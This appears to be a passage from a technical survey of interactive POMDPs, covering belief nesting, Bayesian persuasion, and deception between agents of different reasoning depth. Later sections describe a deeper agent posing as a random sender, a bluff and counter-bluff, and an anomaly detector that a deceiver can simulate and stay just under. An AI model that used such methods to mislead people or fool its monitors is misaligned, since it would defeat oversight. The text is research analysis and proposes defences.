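In an ordinary POMDP, an agent's actions can change any part of the state. Once the state includes a model of *j*, some of *i*'s actions could in principle change what *j* remembers hearing, what she believes or how much she minds meeting the tiger. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi, who give "mind control" as an example, think this would violate *j*'s autonomy. They rule it out with the model non-manipulability assumption: "Agents' actions do not change the other agents' models directly."

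The model non-observability assumption does the same for what agents can perceive: "Agents cannot observe other's models directly." What *j* has heard, what she believes and what she wants are all private. As Shinde, Doshi and Setayeshfar (2020), in *Active Deception using Factored Interactive POMDPs to Recognize Cyber Attacker's Intent*, explain, these two assumptions are the reason that models appear in neither function:

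| | Without the assumption | With the assumption |
|---|---|---|
| **Transition function** | *ISᵢ* × *A* × *ISᵢ* → [0, 1] | *S* × *A* × *S* → [0, 1] |
| **Observation function** | *ISᵢ* × *A* × Ωᵢ → [0, 1] | *S* × *A* × Ωᵢ → [0, 1] |

Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi also describe non-manipulability as a simplification, and it is a large one. With two positions for the tiger and nine joint actions, the transition function is a table of 2 × 9 × 2 = 36 numbers. If the state also included *j*'s models, and *j* could have only five different beliefs, there would be ten interactive states and the table would need 10 × 9 × 10 = 900 numbers. But *j*'s belief can be any number between 0 and 1, so no finite table would be enough.

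Both assumptions rule out only direct access, so *i* can still influence *j*'s beliefs indirectly. If *i* opens a door, *j* may hear the creak and conclude that the tiger has moved. The action of *i* led to this change, but *j* made it herself by updating on what she heard. *How to Do Things with Words* (Gmytrasiewicz, 2020) adds messages to the framework and keeps both assumptions. Sending a message is an action for the speaker, and receiving it is an observation for the listener, who considers the speaker's motives when interpreting it. Similarly, *i* can infer what *j* probably believes from creaks, messages and its knowledge of her hearing, but it can't observe her beliefs directly.

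### Updating a belief about the tiger and about *j*

After each turn, *i* has to revise its belief about the tiger and its belief about *j* together. Let θⱼ be *j*'s type, which consists of her belief *bⱼ* and her frame. Primes mark values after the turn, and *a* is the joint action. The new belief is

$$b_i'(s',\theta_j') = \beta \sum_{s,\theta_j} b_i(s,\theta_j) \sum_{a_j} P(a_j \mid \theta_j)\, T_i(s,a,s')\, O_i(s',a,o_i) \sum_{o_j} O_j(s',a,o_j)\, \tau(b_j,a_j,o_j,b_j').$$

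The first sum covers only the types with the same frame as θⱼ′, and β is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. *P*(*aⱼ* | θⱼ) is the probability that *j* takes action *aⱼ*. To find it, *i* solves *j*'s decision problem and gives probability 0 to every action that isn't optimal for *j*. If several actions are optimal, *i* divides the probability equally among them. The last factor, τ, is 1 if an agent with belief *bⱼ* who takes action *aⱼ* and observes *oⱼ* ends up with belief *bⱼ*′, and 0 otherwise.

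To update its beliefs, *i* must average over *j*'s possible actions and observations, in addition to what a POMDP update requires. It must also compute how *j* would update her beliefs after each observation she might have made. If *j* also models *i*, her update includes an update of that model, and so on down to level 0.

In the earlier example, both agents start at 50%, *i* knows this, and both listen once. Agent *i* hears a growl from the left and no creak. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi calculate *i*'s new belief in two steps, prediction and correction.

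In the prediction step, *i* works out that *j* will listen, so the tiger will stay where it is. If the tiger is on the left, *j* will hear it there with probability 0.85, and her belief that it is on the left will become 85%. If she hears it on the right instead, that belief will become 15%. The tiger is equally likely to be on either side, which gives the predicted probabilities in the table below.

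In the correction step, *i* multiplies each probability by the chance of hearing what it in fact heard. A growl from the left has a chance of 0.85 if the tiger is on the left and 0.15 if it is on the right. Silence has a chance of 0.9 in every row, so it makes no difference. Finally, *i* rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

| Tiger | *j*'s belief that it is on the left | Predicted | Chance of the growl | Corrected |
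|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 85% | 0.425 | 0.85 | 0.7225 |
| Left | 15% | 0.075 | 0.85 | 0.1275 |
| Right | 85% | 0.075 | 0.15 | 0.0225 |
| Right | 15% | 0.425 | 0.15 | 0.1275 |

The first two rows add up to 0.85, so *i* is 85% sure that the tiger is on the left. If *i* has one step remaining, it should listen again, because opening the right-hand door has an expected reward of −6.5 and listening has a reward of −1.

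### Where the derivation uses each assumption

Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi derive the update in an appendix. They begin with Bayes' rule in its general form, in which the probability of anything that happens on a turn could depend on the whole interactive state. They then replace these probabilities one at a time with simpler ones:

| Probability of | Replaced by | What this takes for granted |
|---|---|---|
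| *j*'s action | *P*(*aⱼ* \| θⱼ) | *j*'s choice doesn't depend on *i*'s choice on the same turn |
| *i*'s observation | *Oᵢ*(*s*′, *a*, *oᵢ*) | *i* can't see *j*'s model |
| The next physical state | *Tᵢ*(*s*, *a*, *s*′) | Models affect the physical state only through actions |
| *j*'s next frame | 1 if it is the same as before, 0 if not | Nothing changes *j*'s frame |
| *j*'s observation | *Oⱼ*(*s*′, *a*, *oⱼ*) | *j* can't see *i*'s model |
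| *j*'s next belief | τ(*bⱼ*, *aⱼ*, *oⱼ*, *bⱼ*′) | *j*'s belief changes only when she updates it |

The appendix cites non-manipulability for the step about *j*'s frame and non-observability for the step about *j*'s observation. It cites no assumption for the matching simplification for *i*'s own observation, although this is the step that prevents *i* from seeing what *j* believes. The last step also depends on non-manipulability, since it allows an action to change *j*'s beliefs only through what she observes.

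Two steps in the derivation need more than the assumptions provide. Non-manipulability means that agents' actions don't directly change *j*'s frame, but the derivation requires that nothing changes it. For example, she couldn't discover during the game that her hearing is worse than she thought, or gradually stop minding the tiger.

The step about the physical state requires the separate assumption that *j*'s beliefs affect the world only through her actions. A poker player who blushes when she bluffs is a counterexample, because her face changes without her choosing to do anything. A modeller could treat blushing as an action, but an intentional model would then predict that she blushes only when it benefits her.

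### If *i* could see what *j* believes

To see what non-observability rules out, suppose that *i* can observe *j*'s belief once, after hearing the growl from the left. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi don't consider this case, but it is easy to work out from their numbers.

If *i* sees that *j* is at 85%, it can discard the two rows of the table in which she is at 15%. The probability that the tiger is on the left becomes

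$$\frac{0.7225}{0.7225 + 0.0225} \approx 0.97.$$

Opening the right-hand door is now worth about 6.7, compared with −1 for listening, so *i* should open it. If *i* sees that *j* is at 15%, the two growls cancel out, leaving the tiger equally likely to be on either side, and *i* should listen. The probability that *i* will see 85% is 0.745, and the probability that it will see 15% is 0.255. Looking therefore raises the expected value of the last step from −1 to about 4.7.

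The look is valuable because *j*'s belief shows which growl she heard. The look therefore makes *i* exactly as confident as hearing a second growl itself would have. Gmytrasiewicz similarly notes that a message reporting a belief can be equivalent to one reporting an observation if the listener knows that the speaker is sincere and how well the speaker can hear.

The current framework doesn't let *i* observe *j*'s belief directly, because the probability of seeing "85%" depends on *bⱼ*, and the observation function doesn't take *bⱼ* as an input. The function would have to become *Oᵢ*(*s*′, *bⱼ*′, *a*, *oᵢ*). Bayes' rule would still work, and the rows in which *j*'s belief is 15% would be multiplied by 0 and drop out.

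### If *i* could change what *j* believes

Now suppose that *i* can't see *j*'s belief but has a fourth action, "reset", which returns it to 50% whatever she has heard. Like listening, a reset doesn't move the tiger. The transition function now has to specify what happens to her belief as well:

$$T_i^{*}\big((s,b_j),(\text{reset},a_j),(s',b_j')\big) = \begin{cases} T_i\big(s,(\text{listen},a_j),s'\big) & \text{if } b_j' = 0.5,\\[2pt] 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

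On a turn when *i* resets, this function also replaces the part of the belief update that deals with *j*'s observations. What she hears on that turn does not affect her belief.

If *i* resets *j* after the turn in the table, the four rows become two. The tiger is on the left with probability 0.85 and on the right with probability 0.15, and in both cases *j* is at 50%. This could be useful to *i* if *j* follows the rule of waiting for a lead of two growls, because at 50% she needs two more growls before she opens a door. At 85% she needs only one more to open the right-hand door, after which the tiger would move and *i* would have to start again.

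The reset also deprives *i* of some information. Before it, *j*'s belief was connected to the tiger's position, so *i* could have learned something about the tiger from her next action. If she had opened the right-hand door, for example, this would have suggested she had heard two growls from the left. After the reset, what she heard earlier no longer affects what she does.

An agent at 85% can also return to 50% without interference, by hearing a growl from the right, which is much more likely when the tiger is on the right. A reset has the same effect wherever the tiger is, so *j*'s belief no longer summarises what she has heard. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi prove that an agent in an interactive POMDP, as they define it, can safely forget its past observations, just as it can in an ordinary POMDP. But an agent whose belief someone else can overwrite would do better to remember them.

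The same method would work for changes to *j*'s frame. If *i* could make her stop minding the tiger, the transition function would have to give the probability of each new frame, and her frame would no longer be constant in the update.

### How much depends on where the modeller draws the line

Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi add two footnotes that make the assumptions less strict than they seem. If *i* can change or observe the factors that affect how well *j* perceives things, the modeller can include those factors in the physical state. Suppose *i* can put earmuffs on *j*. This changes how well *j* hears, and her hearing is part of her frame. But the modeller can make whether she is wearing earmuffs part of the physical state, and let the probability that she hears correctly depend on it. Her frame then describes her hearing both with and without earmuffs, so putting them on her changes only the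 physical state.

Shinde and colleagues do something similar in a model of a computer set up to trap intruders. Their physical state has 11 variables and 4,608 possible values. One variable controls whether the computer gives the attacker false reports about the access he has gained. The defender can change this variable, and the attacker then draws his own conclusions from what he sees.

A modeller can do this with preferences too. If *i* pays *j* to stay away from the doors, the money is part of the physical state. The payment changes how *j* behaves, but she values money and dislikes tigers just as much as before.

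Ng, Boakye and colleagues, in *Bayes-Adaptive Interactive POMDPs* (2012), use the same idea to relax the assumption that frames are fixed. Their agents don't know how reliable their observations are or how actions affect the world, and estimate both by counting what happens. The physical state includes these counts, so parts of an agent's frame can change as the agent learns. In their preliminary results, an agent that learned this way received more reward than one that started from the same model and didn't learn. However, the counts greatly increase the number of states. In the two-agent tiger problem, where each agent has six possible observations, the ordinary version has four states, not counting the agents' beliefs. By Ng and colleagues' formula, their version can have up to about 36 million once each agent has made ten observations.

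A modeller can move so much into the physical state that the assumptions may not rule out anything. Non-observability, at least, doesn't limit how much *i* can know. Suppose the physical state includes the sound that reaches *j*'s ear, and *i* has a microphone there. Since *i* knows that she started at 50% and how she interprets growls, it can work out that she is now at 85%. It is then 97% sure where the tiger is, just as it would be if it could see her belief, even though it has never observed her model.

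Whether non-manipulability rules anything out depends on what kind of model *j* has. Suppose *j* forgets what she hears, so after each growl she writes "left" or "right" in a notebook, which *i* can alter. If *j* is a simple machine that opens the door opposite the side written in the notebook, the predictions are the same whether the modeller counts the notebook as part of the machine or as part of the room.

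If *j* is a rational agent, it does make a difference. Suppose she reads "left" in the notebook after a single growl. If she trusts the notebook, she will be 85% sure that the tiger is on the left, and *i* can control her belief completely. But suppose she thinks there is a 50% chance that *i* has replaced her note with "left", regardless of what she wrote. She would then expect to read "left" with probability 0.925 if the tiger is on the left and 0.575 if it is on the right, so her belief should be

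$$\frac{0.925}{0.925 + 0.575} \approx 0.62.$$

If she is certain that *i* always writes "left", she learns nothing from the notebook and her belief stays at 50%. An action that directly set her belief to 85% would work equally well in all three cases, however suspicious she was.

Non-manipulability therefore constrains *i* whenever *j* is rational, wherever the modeller draws the line between *j* and her surroundings. Anything *i* does to those surroundings affects her beliefs only in the way she thinks it should, so how far *i* can influence her depends on what she believes about *i*. Non-observability is a weaker constraint, because although *i* cannot read her belief directly, it can get the same information if it can observe enough of what she observes.

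### What carries over from the POMDP

The value of a belief in an interactive POMDP has the same form as in a POMDP, except that *i* averages its reward over *j*'s possible actions, using its model of *j*.

For agents with finitely many levels of nested beliefs, Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi prove that two useful properties of POMDPs still hold. The first is that value iteration converges. Value iteration is a method that starts from any estimate of the values and improves it repeatedly, each time looking one step further ahead. Every round multiplies the largest error by at most γ, the discount factor. To bring the error down to ε, the number of rounds needed is

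$$N = \left\lceil \frac{\log\big(R_{max}/\epsilon(1-\gamma)\big)}{\log(1/\gamma)} \right\rceil,$$

where *R*ₘₐₓ is a bound on the size of the rewards. In the tiger problem the largest payoff in size is 100. With a discount factor of 0.9, 88 rounds are enough to bring every value within 0.1 of the truth.

They also prove that the value function is piecewise linear and convex. With one step left in the one-agent tiger problem, each action's value is a straight line when plotted against the agent's belief *b*: 110*b* − 100 for opening the right-hand door, −1 for listening and 10 − 110*b* for opening the left-hand door. The value of a belief is the height of the highest line at that point. With more steps left, each line corresponds to a complete plan, such as "listen, then open the right-hand door if the growl comes from the left". A program can therefore compare a limited set of plans instead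 of calculating a value for every possible belief. Beliefs in an interactive POMDP have more dimensions, but the principle is the same.

Neither proof depends on the assumption that *i* cannot see or change *j*'s model. Value iteration converges because rewards are bounded and later ones are discounted. The value function is piecewise linear because the expected payoff of a fixed plan is an average over interactive states, weighted by *i*'s belief.

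If *j* can see what *i* believes, her behaviour may depend on *i*'s belief. Suppose *j* offers a bet that pays *i* if the tiger is on the left, and sets the prize equal to *b*, the probability she sees *i* give to this. The expected prize is then *b* × *b* = *b*², which is not linear in *b*. The derivation therefore needs the assumption that *j* cannot see *i*'s model to keep the value function piecewise linear.

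Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi also compare the values for an agent that models *j* and one that treats her as noise. With one step left, the values are the same. With two steps left, modelling *j* is better because *i* knows that she will behave differently on her last turn. With three steps left, *i* also benefits from tracking her belief. Even so, *i* does worse than it would alone, because *j* may still move the tiger.

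### What planning costs

An agent that considers up to *M* models at each of *l* levels has to solve on the order of *M^l* POMDPs. Solving even one POMDP for a fixed number of steps is PSPACE-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as every problem that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory. No known method solves all such problems in a reasonable time. For an unlimited number of steps, solving a POMDP is undecidable, so no program can be guaranteed to find the best plan in every case.

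The number of models also tends to grow during play. Even if *i* knows exactly what *j* believes at the start, each of the six things she might observe on a turn can lead to a different belief, so after three turns there could be as many as 6³ = 216 beliefs. Some will coincide in the tiger problem, where a growl from each side can return her to her starting belief, but this isn't guaranteed in general. *Interactive POMDP Lite* (2013) uses "curse of dimensionality" for the size of the set of interactive states, which includes all the beliefs that *j* might have. The separate "curse of history" is that the number of possible plans grows exponentially with the number of steps planned ahead. Nesting beliefs makes both problems worse, which the paper calls the "curse of nested reasoning".

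Even storing a deeply nested belief can be difficult. At level 1, *i*'s belief about *j* is a curve that shows how likely each of her possible beliefs is. At level 2, it is a probability distribution over such curves. Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz point out that there may be no limit to how many numbers are needed to describe one of these curves, so a program can't store a level-2 belief in any simple way. They also considered turning the problem into an ordinary POMDP, for which many approximate methods exist, but this wasn't straightforward. The transition function would have to include *j*'s nested beliefs, and writing it down would require solving her models.

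Each additional agent increases the computation required. If there are five other agents and *i* considers ten models of each, there are 100,000 combinations of models for every physical state. Sonu, Chen and Doshi (2015), in *Individual Planning in Agent Populations*, reduce the computation by using what they call anonymity, meaning that only the number of agents taking each action matters, not which agents they are. Five agents with three actions each can act in 243 different ways, but there are only 21 possible sets of counts. This wouldn't help where it matters which agent takes which action.

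Recent work still avoids the exact calculation. *NestRL* (2026) calls exact belief tracking in interactive POMDPs intractable and presents a method for training AI systems to cooperate with people. The method trains an agent at each level with a fixed set of partners from the level below. The agent learns to compress the history of the interaction into a short list of numbers, which replaces an explicit belief about its partner. A paper in the *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also criticizes the exponential amount of computation that nesting requires, and represents all the agents' beliefs together as a single point in a geometric space. It covers only beliefs about the world, so an agent using this method would have no explicit representation of what other agents think it believes.

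## Changing another agent's beliefs through what it observes

An agent influences another indirectly when it changes what she observes and lets her draw her own conclusions. Examples range from putting up a road sign to bluffing at poker.

To plan it, *i* has to predict what *j* will observe after each of its possible actions, how she will revise her beliefs, and what she will then do. Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Deception in a Cognitive Hierarchy with Off-Policy Counterfactual Anomaly Detection*, write the effect as a product, where π stands for an agent's plan and primes mark the next turn:

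$$\frac{\partial P(a_j')}{\partial \pi_i} = \frac{\partial P(a_j')}{\partial \pi_j'} \cdot \frac{\partial \pi_j'}{\partial b_j'} \cdot \frac{\partial b_j'}{\partial \pi_i}$$

From right to left, the three factors are how *i*'s plan changes *j*'s belief, how her belief changes her plan, and how her plan changes the probability of each of her actions. If any factor is zero, *i* has no influence on her. For example, she may have missed what *i* did, or she may intend to listen whatever she believes. Alon and colleagues also separate an action's immediate effect on *i*'s payoff from its gradual effect through *j*'s later behaviour. *i* can therefore benefit from losing a little now to change what *j* does later.

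### Messages between partners

Gmytrasiewicz adds messages to the interactive POMDP. A message changes only the listener's beliefs, not the physical state, so it is worth sending only if the new beliefs lead to better actions. In his example, a cooperative tiger problem, both agents gain 20 if they open the prize door together, lose 50 if they open the tiger's door together, and lose 100 if they open different doors. Agent *i* therefore has to know what *j* will do as well as where the tiger is. When *i* is 94% sure that the tiger is on the left, opening the right-hand door is worth about 16 if *j* is certain to open it too. If there is a 20% chance that *j* will open the left-hand door instead, opening the right-hand door is worth about −7.

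Growls are only 60% accurate in this version. From the second turn, each agent tells the other how sure it is. If both keep hearing growls from the left, *i*'s belief that the tiger is there grows faster than it would without messages:

| Growls *i* has heard | Without messages | With messages |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% |
| 2 | 69% | 77% |
| 3 | 77% | 88% |
| 4 | 83% | 94% |

Without messages, *i* would need seven growls to reach 94%.

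The third row shows why *i* needs a model of *j* to interpret what she tells it. She has just reported that she is 77% sure, which is what three growls from the left would justify. But *i* heard one of those growls itself and reported it to her, and she had already reported another to *i*. Only one is new to *i*, so its belief rises to 88%. If *i* counted her report as three new growls, its belief would rise to 94%.

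These figures assume that *j* is sincere, but the framework doesn't require it. The listener weighs each message by the probability that the speaker would send it, given the speaker's beliefs and goals. Suppose *i* has heard one growl from the left and *j* says she has too. If *i* trusts her, it becomes 69% sure. If it thinks there is a 50% chance that she would say "left" whatever she had heard, it becomes only 63% sure. A speaker may stay honest because she expects to deal with the listener again. In Gmytrasiewicz's example, a friend who lies about the temperature as a prank may find that nobody believes him the next time.

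### Informing, signalling, persuading and deceiving

The partners in the tiger problem inform each other by passing on evidence that tends to make the other's beliefs more accurate. An agent signals when it reveals something about itself by doing what an agent of another type would not find worthwhile. It persuades when it tries to change another agent's action by choosing what evidence that agent will receive, and it deceives when it leaves that agent's beliefs less accurate than they could have been. One act can do more than one of these.

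The established shop in the earlier example could signal that it has low costs by cutting its prices before the newcomer decides whether to open. Suppose keeping the newcomer out is worth 3 to the established shop, and an early price cut costs it 1 if its costs are low and 5 if they are high. Only a low-cost shop would make the cut, so the newcomer can treat low prices as proof of low costs. But if the cut costs a high-cost shop only 2, that shop will want to make it too. Once both types cut their prices, the newcomer learns nothing from a low price. If it initially thought the two types were equally likely, it stays out, because it would need to be more than 60% sure that the shop's costs were high before opening.

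It is debatable whether the high-cost shop is deceiving anyone, because the newcomer knows what is going on. *Maybe Lying Can't Exist*, an online essay, raises the same problem with a predator that copies its prey's mating signal. Once the prey has adapted, it treats the signal as equally likely to come from a mate or a predator, so the signal no longer shifts its beliefs in the wrong direction.

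Sobel (2019), in *Lying and Deception in Games*, argues that deception can occur in equilibrium, and so even when the audience knows what to expect. He separates deception from lying, which depends on the accepted meaning of a message, and from damage, which depends on the consequences. In the published version, *Lying and deception in games*, a message deceives if it leads to beliefs farther from the truth than another feasible message would. By this standard the high-cost shop deceives the newcomer, because keeping its prices up would have revealed its high costs.

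What a sender can achieve also depends on whether it can lie and whether it has committed itself to a rule for choosing its messages. Frechette (2017) sorts three standard models in this way:

| Model | Can the audience verify the message? | Is the sender committed to a rule? |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap talk | No | No |
| Disclosure | Yes | No |
| Bayesian persuasion | No | Yes |

In a disclosure game, as *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* explains, the sender can withhold information but cannot lie.

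### How far a sender can move a Bayesian audience

Suppose the audience updates by Bayes' rule and knows how the sender chooses its messages. As in the test for a common prior, the audience's possible new beliefs then average to its old one, so the sender cannot change what it believes on average. For a hypothesis *h* and messages *m*,

$$\sum_m P(m)\,P(h \mid m) = \sum_m P(h,m) = P(h)$$

A sender can still change how often the audience does what the sender wants. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) shows this with a prosecutor and a judge, who both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The judge wants to reach the right verdict and convicts if she is at least 50% sure of guilt. The prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. He decides how to investigate, such as which witnesses to call and which forensic tests to order, but the law requires him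 to report the full outcome.

Without an investigation, the judge acquits everyone. If the investigation always reveals the truth, she convicts 30% of defendants. The prosecutor's best choice is an investigation that points to guilt for every guilty defendant and also for three-sevenths of the innocent ones. For 100 defendants, it produces these results:

| | Points to guilt | Points to innocence | Total |
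|---|---|---|---|
| **Guilty** | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| **Innocent** | 30 | 40 | 70 |
| **Judge's belief in guilt** | 50% | 0% | 30% on average |

The judge convicts 60 of the 100, and half of those she convicts are innocent. She does this even though she knows the prosecutor designed the investigation to get as many convictions as possible. A result that points to guilt leaves her belief in the defendant's guilt at exactly 50%, and Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that she convicts when she is indifferent. She gains nothing from the investigation, because she reaches the right verdict in 70 cases, the same number as if she acquitted everyone.

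The prosecutor can't get more than 60% of defendants convicted. If the judge convicts a share *c* of defendants, her belief in guilt must be at least 50% in those cases, so her average belief across all defendants is at least *c*/2. That average must equal her prior belief of 30%, so *c* cannot exceed 60%.

The prosecutor gains from the investigation because the judge switches from acquitting to convicting when her belief that the defendant is guilty reaches 50%. She would acquit at 30% anyway, so he loses nothing when a result lowers her belief to zero. If she instead set a sentence in proportion to her belief, and he wanted the longest sentence on average, no investigation would help him.

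Kamenica and Gentzkow give a general method for finding the highest payoff a sender can expect. They plot the sender's payoff against the audience's belief, then draw the lowest concave curve that is nowhere below that plot. The curve's height at the audience's starting belief is the highest expected payoff. For the prosecutor, the curve rises in a straight line from 0 at a belief of 0 to 1 at a belief of 50%, so its height at the starting belief of 30% is 0.6.

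### What the prosecutor depends on

The prosecutor's success depends on having to report the outcome honestly. If he could say anything, he would always claim the defendant was guilty, and the judge would ignore him. Frechette describes an intermediate game in which the sender announces a rule for choosing the message, learns the truth, and may then secretly revise the rule. The message follows the announced rule with probability ρ and the revised one otherwise.

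In the prosecutor's case, the revised rule would always be to report guilt, so at least a share 1 − ρ of innocent defendants would be reported guilty. The judge convicts on such a report only if at most three-sevenths of innocent defendants are reported guilty, so ρ must be at least 4/7, or about 57%. The prosecutor can then still get convictions in 60% of cases by announcing a stricter rule, but he gets none if ρ is lower.

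This kind of commitment is less unusual than it sounds. Kamenica (2019) notes that the outcomes are the same if the sender publicly chooses how much to find out and can then withhold, but not falsify, what he learns.

The prosecutor also needs an accurate model of the judge. Suppose the judge considers convicting an innocent person twice as bad as acquitting a guilty one, so she convicts only if she is at least two-thirds sure of guilt. The investigation in the table leaves her at most 50% sure, so she never convicts. An investigation designed for her would produce convictions in 45% of cases. Robertson finds that the prosecutor can gain even when the judge is extremely averse to wrongful convictions, provided that he doesn't underestimate how averse she is.

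*Data-Driven Persuasion* (2025) considers a prosecutor who doesn't know what share of defendants are guilty, but knows that the court convicts 40% of them. He can use the averaging rule to work out that the share is between 20% and nearly 70%. It would be 20% if the judge was only just persuaded whenever she convicted and certain of innocence whenever she acquitted. It would be nearly 70% if she was certain of guilt whenever she convicted and almost persuaded of it whenever she acquitted.

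The averaging rule also uses the audience's own starting belief, which may be wrong. Alonso and Câmara's *Bayesian persuasion with heterogeneous priors* studies senders and receivers who start from different beliefs. If half of all defendants are actually guilty but the judge starts from 30%, the investigation in the table points to guilt in about 71% of cases. Her belief after the investigation then averages about 36%, so it has moved from 30%, although in this case towards the truth.

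### A sender outside the audience's models

A judge's beliefs can shift much further if she is wrong about the prosecutor himself. Suppose she thinks his investigations always reveal the truth, when he actually reports guilt every time. She will convict everyone, and her average belief in guilt will rise from 30% to 100%.

If she gave even a 1% probability to his always reporting guilt, she would soon find him out. An honest prosecutor reports guilt only 30% of the time, so each report of guilt multiplies the odds that he is dishonest by 1/0.3. After four in a row, she would be about 55% sure that he was dishonest. But a starting probability of zero would stay at zero, because Bayes' rule can only multiply it.

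An agent with finitely nested beliefs always has gaps like this, at its own level and above. The attacker in the study by Shinde and colleagues is in nearly as weak a position. He starts out thinking that decoy files and an active defender are both unlikely, and he can't tell decoys from real data. When he searches, the defender plants a decoy, and the attacker concludes that the computer holds something valuable. He also knows that a computer holds at most one kind of valuable data, so finding two kinds makes him suspect deception. This may help explain why planting all the decoys at once revealed the attacker's intentions less accurately than planting them in response to his actions.

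### Posing as a random sender

Alon and colleagues study a deeper agent deceiving a shallower one in a 12-round ultimatum game. In each round, a sender offers a receiver a share of one unit of money, in steps of a tenth. If the receiver accepts, they divide the money that way, and if it refuses, both get nothing for that round.

The receiver thinks it is facing one of three simple senders, none of which models the receiver. One makes random offers. The other two want to keep as much as possible, but raise their offers after a refusal until they reach a threshold, the least they insist on keeping, which is 0.1 for one and 0.5 for the other. The receiver does best against a threshold sender by refusing low offers until the sender stops improving them. Refusing a random sender doesn't change its later offers, so the receiver should accept whatever it gets.

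The deeper sender has one of the same two thresholds, but it also models the receiver. It can work out the receiver's beliefs, because the receiver learns about the sender only from the offers. It opens with a fairly high offer, which a threshold sender would be very unlikely to make, and the receiver concludes that the offers are random. The sender then reduces its offers sharply, but the receiver keeps accepting them and considers the random sender the most likely type throughout the game. On average, a sender with a threshold of 0.1 keeps 40% more than the receiver expects, and one with a threshold of 0.5 keeps 70% more.

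The receiver's update can't expose the sender because it treats a random sender as making each of the 11 possible offers with probability 1/11. A run of 12 low offers is therefore as likely from a random sender as any other particular sequence of 12 offers.

Someone who looked at the sequence as a whole would be suspicious, because the chance that a random sender makes 11 offers in a row of 0.3 or less is (4/11)¹¹, or about 1 in 68,000. But a receiver using Bayes' rule only compares the hypotheses it already has, so it can't reject all three types at once or add a fourth.

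Alon and colleagues regard shallower agents as bound to be manipulated unless they have some defence outside their models. It is convincing that a shallower receiver can't understand the sender's reasoning, but predicting the sender's behaviour may be easier. The receiver could add a subintentional model of a sender that opens with a high offer and then offers little. That would work until the sender learned about the new model and chose a different pattern.

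### A bluff and a counter-bluff

The same study includes a two-player game with two versions. Chance picks one, which then stays fixed for 12 rounds. In each round, one player chooses a row and the other chooses a column. The table shows what the row player receives, and the column player loses the same amount.

| | Game 1: left | Game 1: middle | Game 1: right | Game 2: left | Game 2: middle | Game 2: right |
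|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 4 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 4 | −2 |
| **Bottom** | 4 | 0 | −2 | 0 | 4 | 2 |

Suppose the row player knows which game they are playing but the column player doesn't, and neither sees any payoffs until the end. The column player can then learn about the game only from the row player's choices.

A simple row player assumes that the column player chooses at random. In game 1 it prefers top, which is worth 2 on average, to bottom, which is worth 2/3. In game 2 it prefers bottom for the same reason. If the column player expects this, it soon works out which game it is in and chooses the column where it loses nothing, which is middle in game 1 and left in game 2.

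A row player that reasons more deeply exploits this inference. In game 1, it plays bottom first, so the column player thinks they are in game 2, chooses left and loses 4 points. The gap between the two players' rewards averaged 7 points.

A column player with a still deeper model recognizes the bluff and plays right, so the row player loses 2 whenever it plays bottom. The row player has no model of an opponent that would do this on purpose, so it attributes the column player's choices to random error and keeps losing.

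### Detecting that none of the models fit

Alon and colleagues propose giving the shallower agent a separate test of whether any of its models fit. After every round, an anomaly detector checks each type of opponent on the agent's list in two ways.

The detector first checks whether the opponent's behaviour is typical of that type. In the row and column game, it compares how often the opponent has chosen each action with how often that type would choose it. In the ultimatum game, a sender's offers may depend on what has happened so far, so the detector simulates many sequences of offers for each type. It then compresses the simulated sequences and the real one with gzip, a common file-compression program. A sequence that keeps repeating an offer usually compresses more than a sequence of random offers.

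The second check compares the agent's total reward so far with the totals it gets in simulations against that type. This check was possible only in the ultimatum game, because payoffs in the other game stay hidden until the end.

The agent permanently discards any type that fails either check. When no types are left, the agent stops relying on its beliefs and switches to a fallback policy. In the ultimatum game, it refuses every further offer, although this costs it money too. In the row and column game, it chooses the row with the best worst-case payoff.

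The detector can detect a deceiver when it departs from the behaviour of the type it is imitating. Any deceiver must do this at some point to profit, because if it always behaved like that type, the victim's replies would already be the right ones and the deceiver would gain nothing from the imitation.

In the simulations, the sender knows about the detector. It still poses as a random sender, but it has to vary its offers and make some generous ones. With one choice of settings, the ratio of the sender's total reward to the receiver's fell by more than 40%. The sender with the lower threshold eventually repeats itself too often and sets off the detector, which ends the trade. The sender with the higher threshold finds generous offers unprofitable, so it deals with the receiver only when the tests are lax.

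In the other game, the row player uses the detector against the deeper column player. When the detector goes off, the fallback policy makes the row player choose top in game 1 and bottom in game 2, as an honest row player would. The column player's best reply is then the column worth nothing to either player, so the gap between their payoffs closes.

A smaller gap doesn't always leave the receiver better off. Against the low-threshold sender, some settings reduced the receiver's reward by more than half compared with having no detector. Strict settings also caused false alarms against truly random senders, and punishing them is pointless because they don't respond to it. No setting was best against every sender. The receiver can use its own models to limit false alarms, but it can't tune the detector to catch an opponent it has no model of. An ordinary mistake in its models could also set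 off the detector. Alon and colleagues suggest that such overactive detection may contribute to paranoia in people.

A deeper agent can also exploit the detector. It can simulate the tests, work out exactly when they will go off, and take as much as it can without triggering them. Alon and colleagues see this as a case of Goodhart's law, the principle that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it for control. They also warn that an opponent could behave generously until the end and then betray the receiver when it is too late to retaliate. An opponent that would profit from a breakdown in trade could set off the detector on purpose.

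### Helping an observer to read one's intentions

An agent can also use a deeper model of someone to make itself easier to understand. Lepers, Thomas and Buffet (2025), in *Observer-Aware Probabilistic Planning under Partial Observability*, consider an agent, such as a robot, that acts while a person watches. The person assumes that the robot is simply carrying out a task, predicts how it would move, and infers what it is doing from what she sees. The robot's reward depends on what she believes, so it chooses its movements partly for their effect on her beliefs.

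The robot can aim to be legible (showing which task it is carrying out), explicable (acting as the observer expects) or predictable (making it easy for her to guess how a movement will end). Earlier work on this kind of planning assumed that the observer sees everything, but Lepers and colleagues allow her view to be partial or unreliable. They assume that the robot knows what she has seen, so it can calculate what she believes.

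In one example, a robot crosses a grid towards one of three possible goals, and some of the cells are hidden from the observer. The robot avoids one cell because passing through it would make the observer think the robot was heading for the wrong goal. In another, the observer's observations are noisy, so the robot takes a longer route on which she can see it better.

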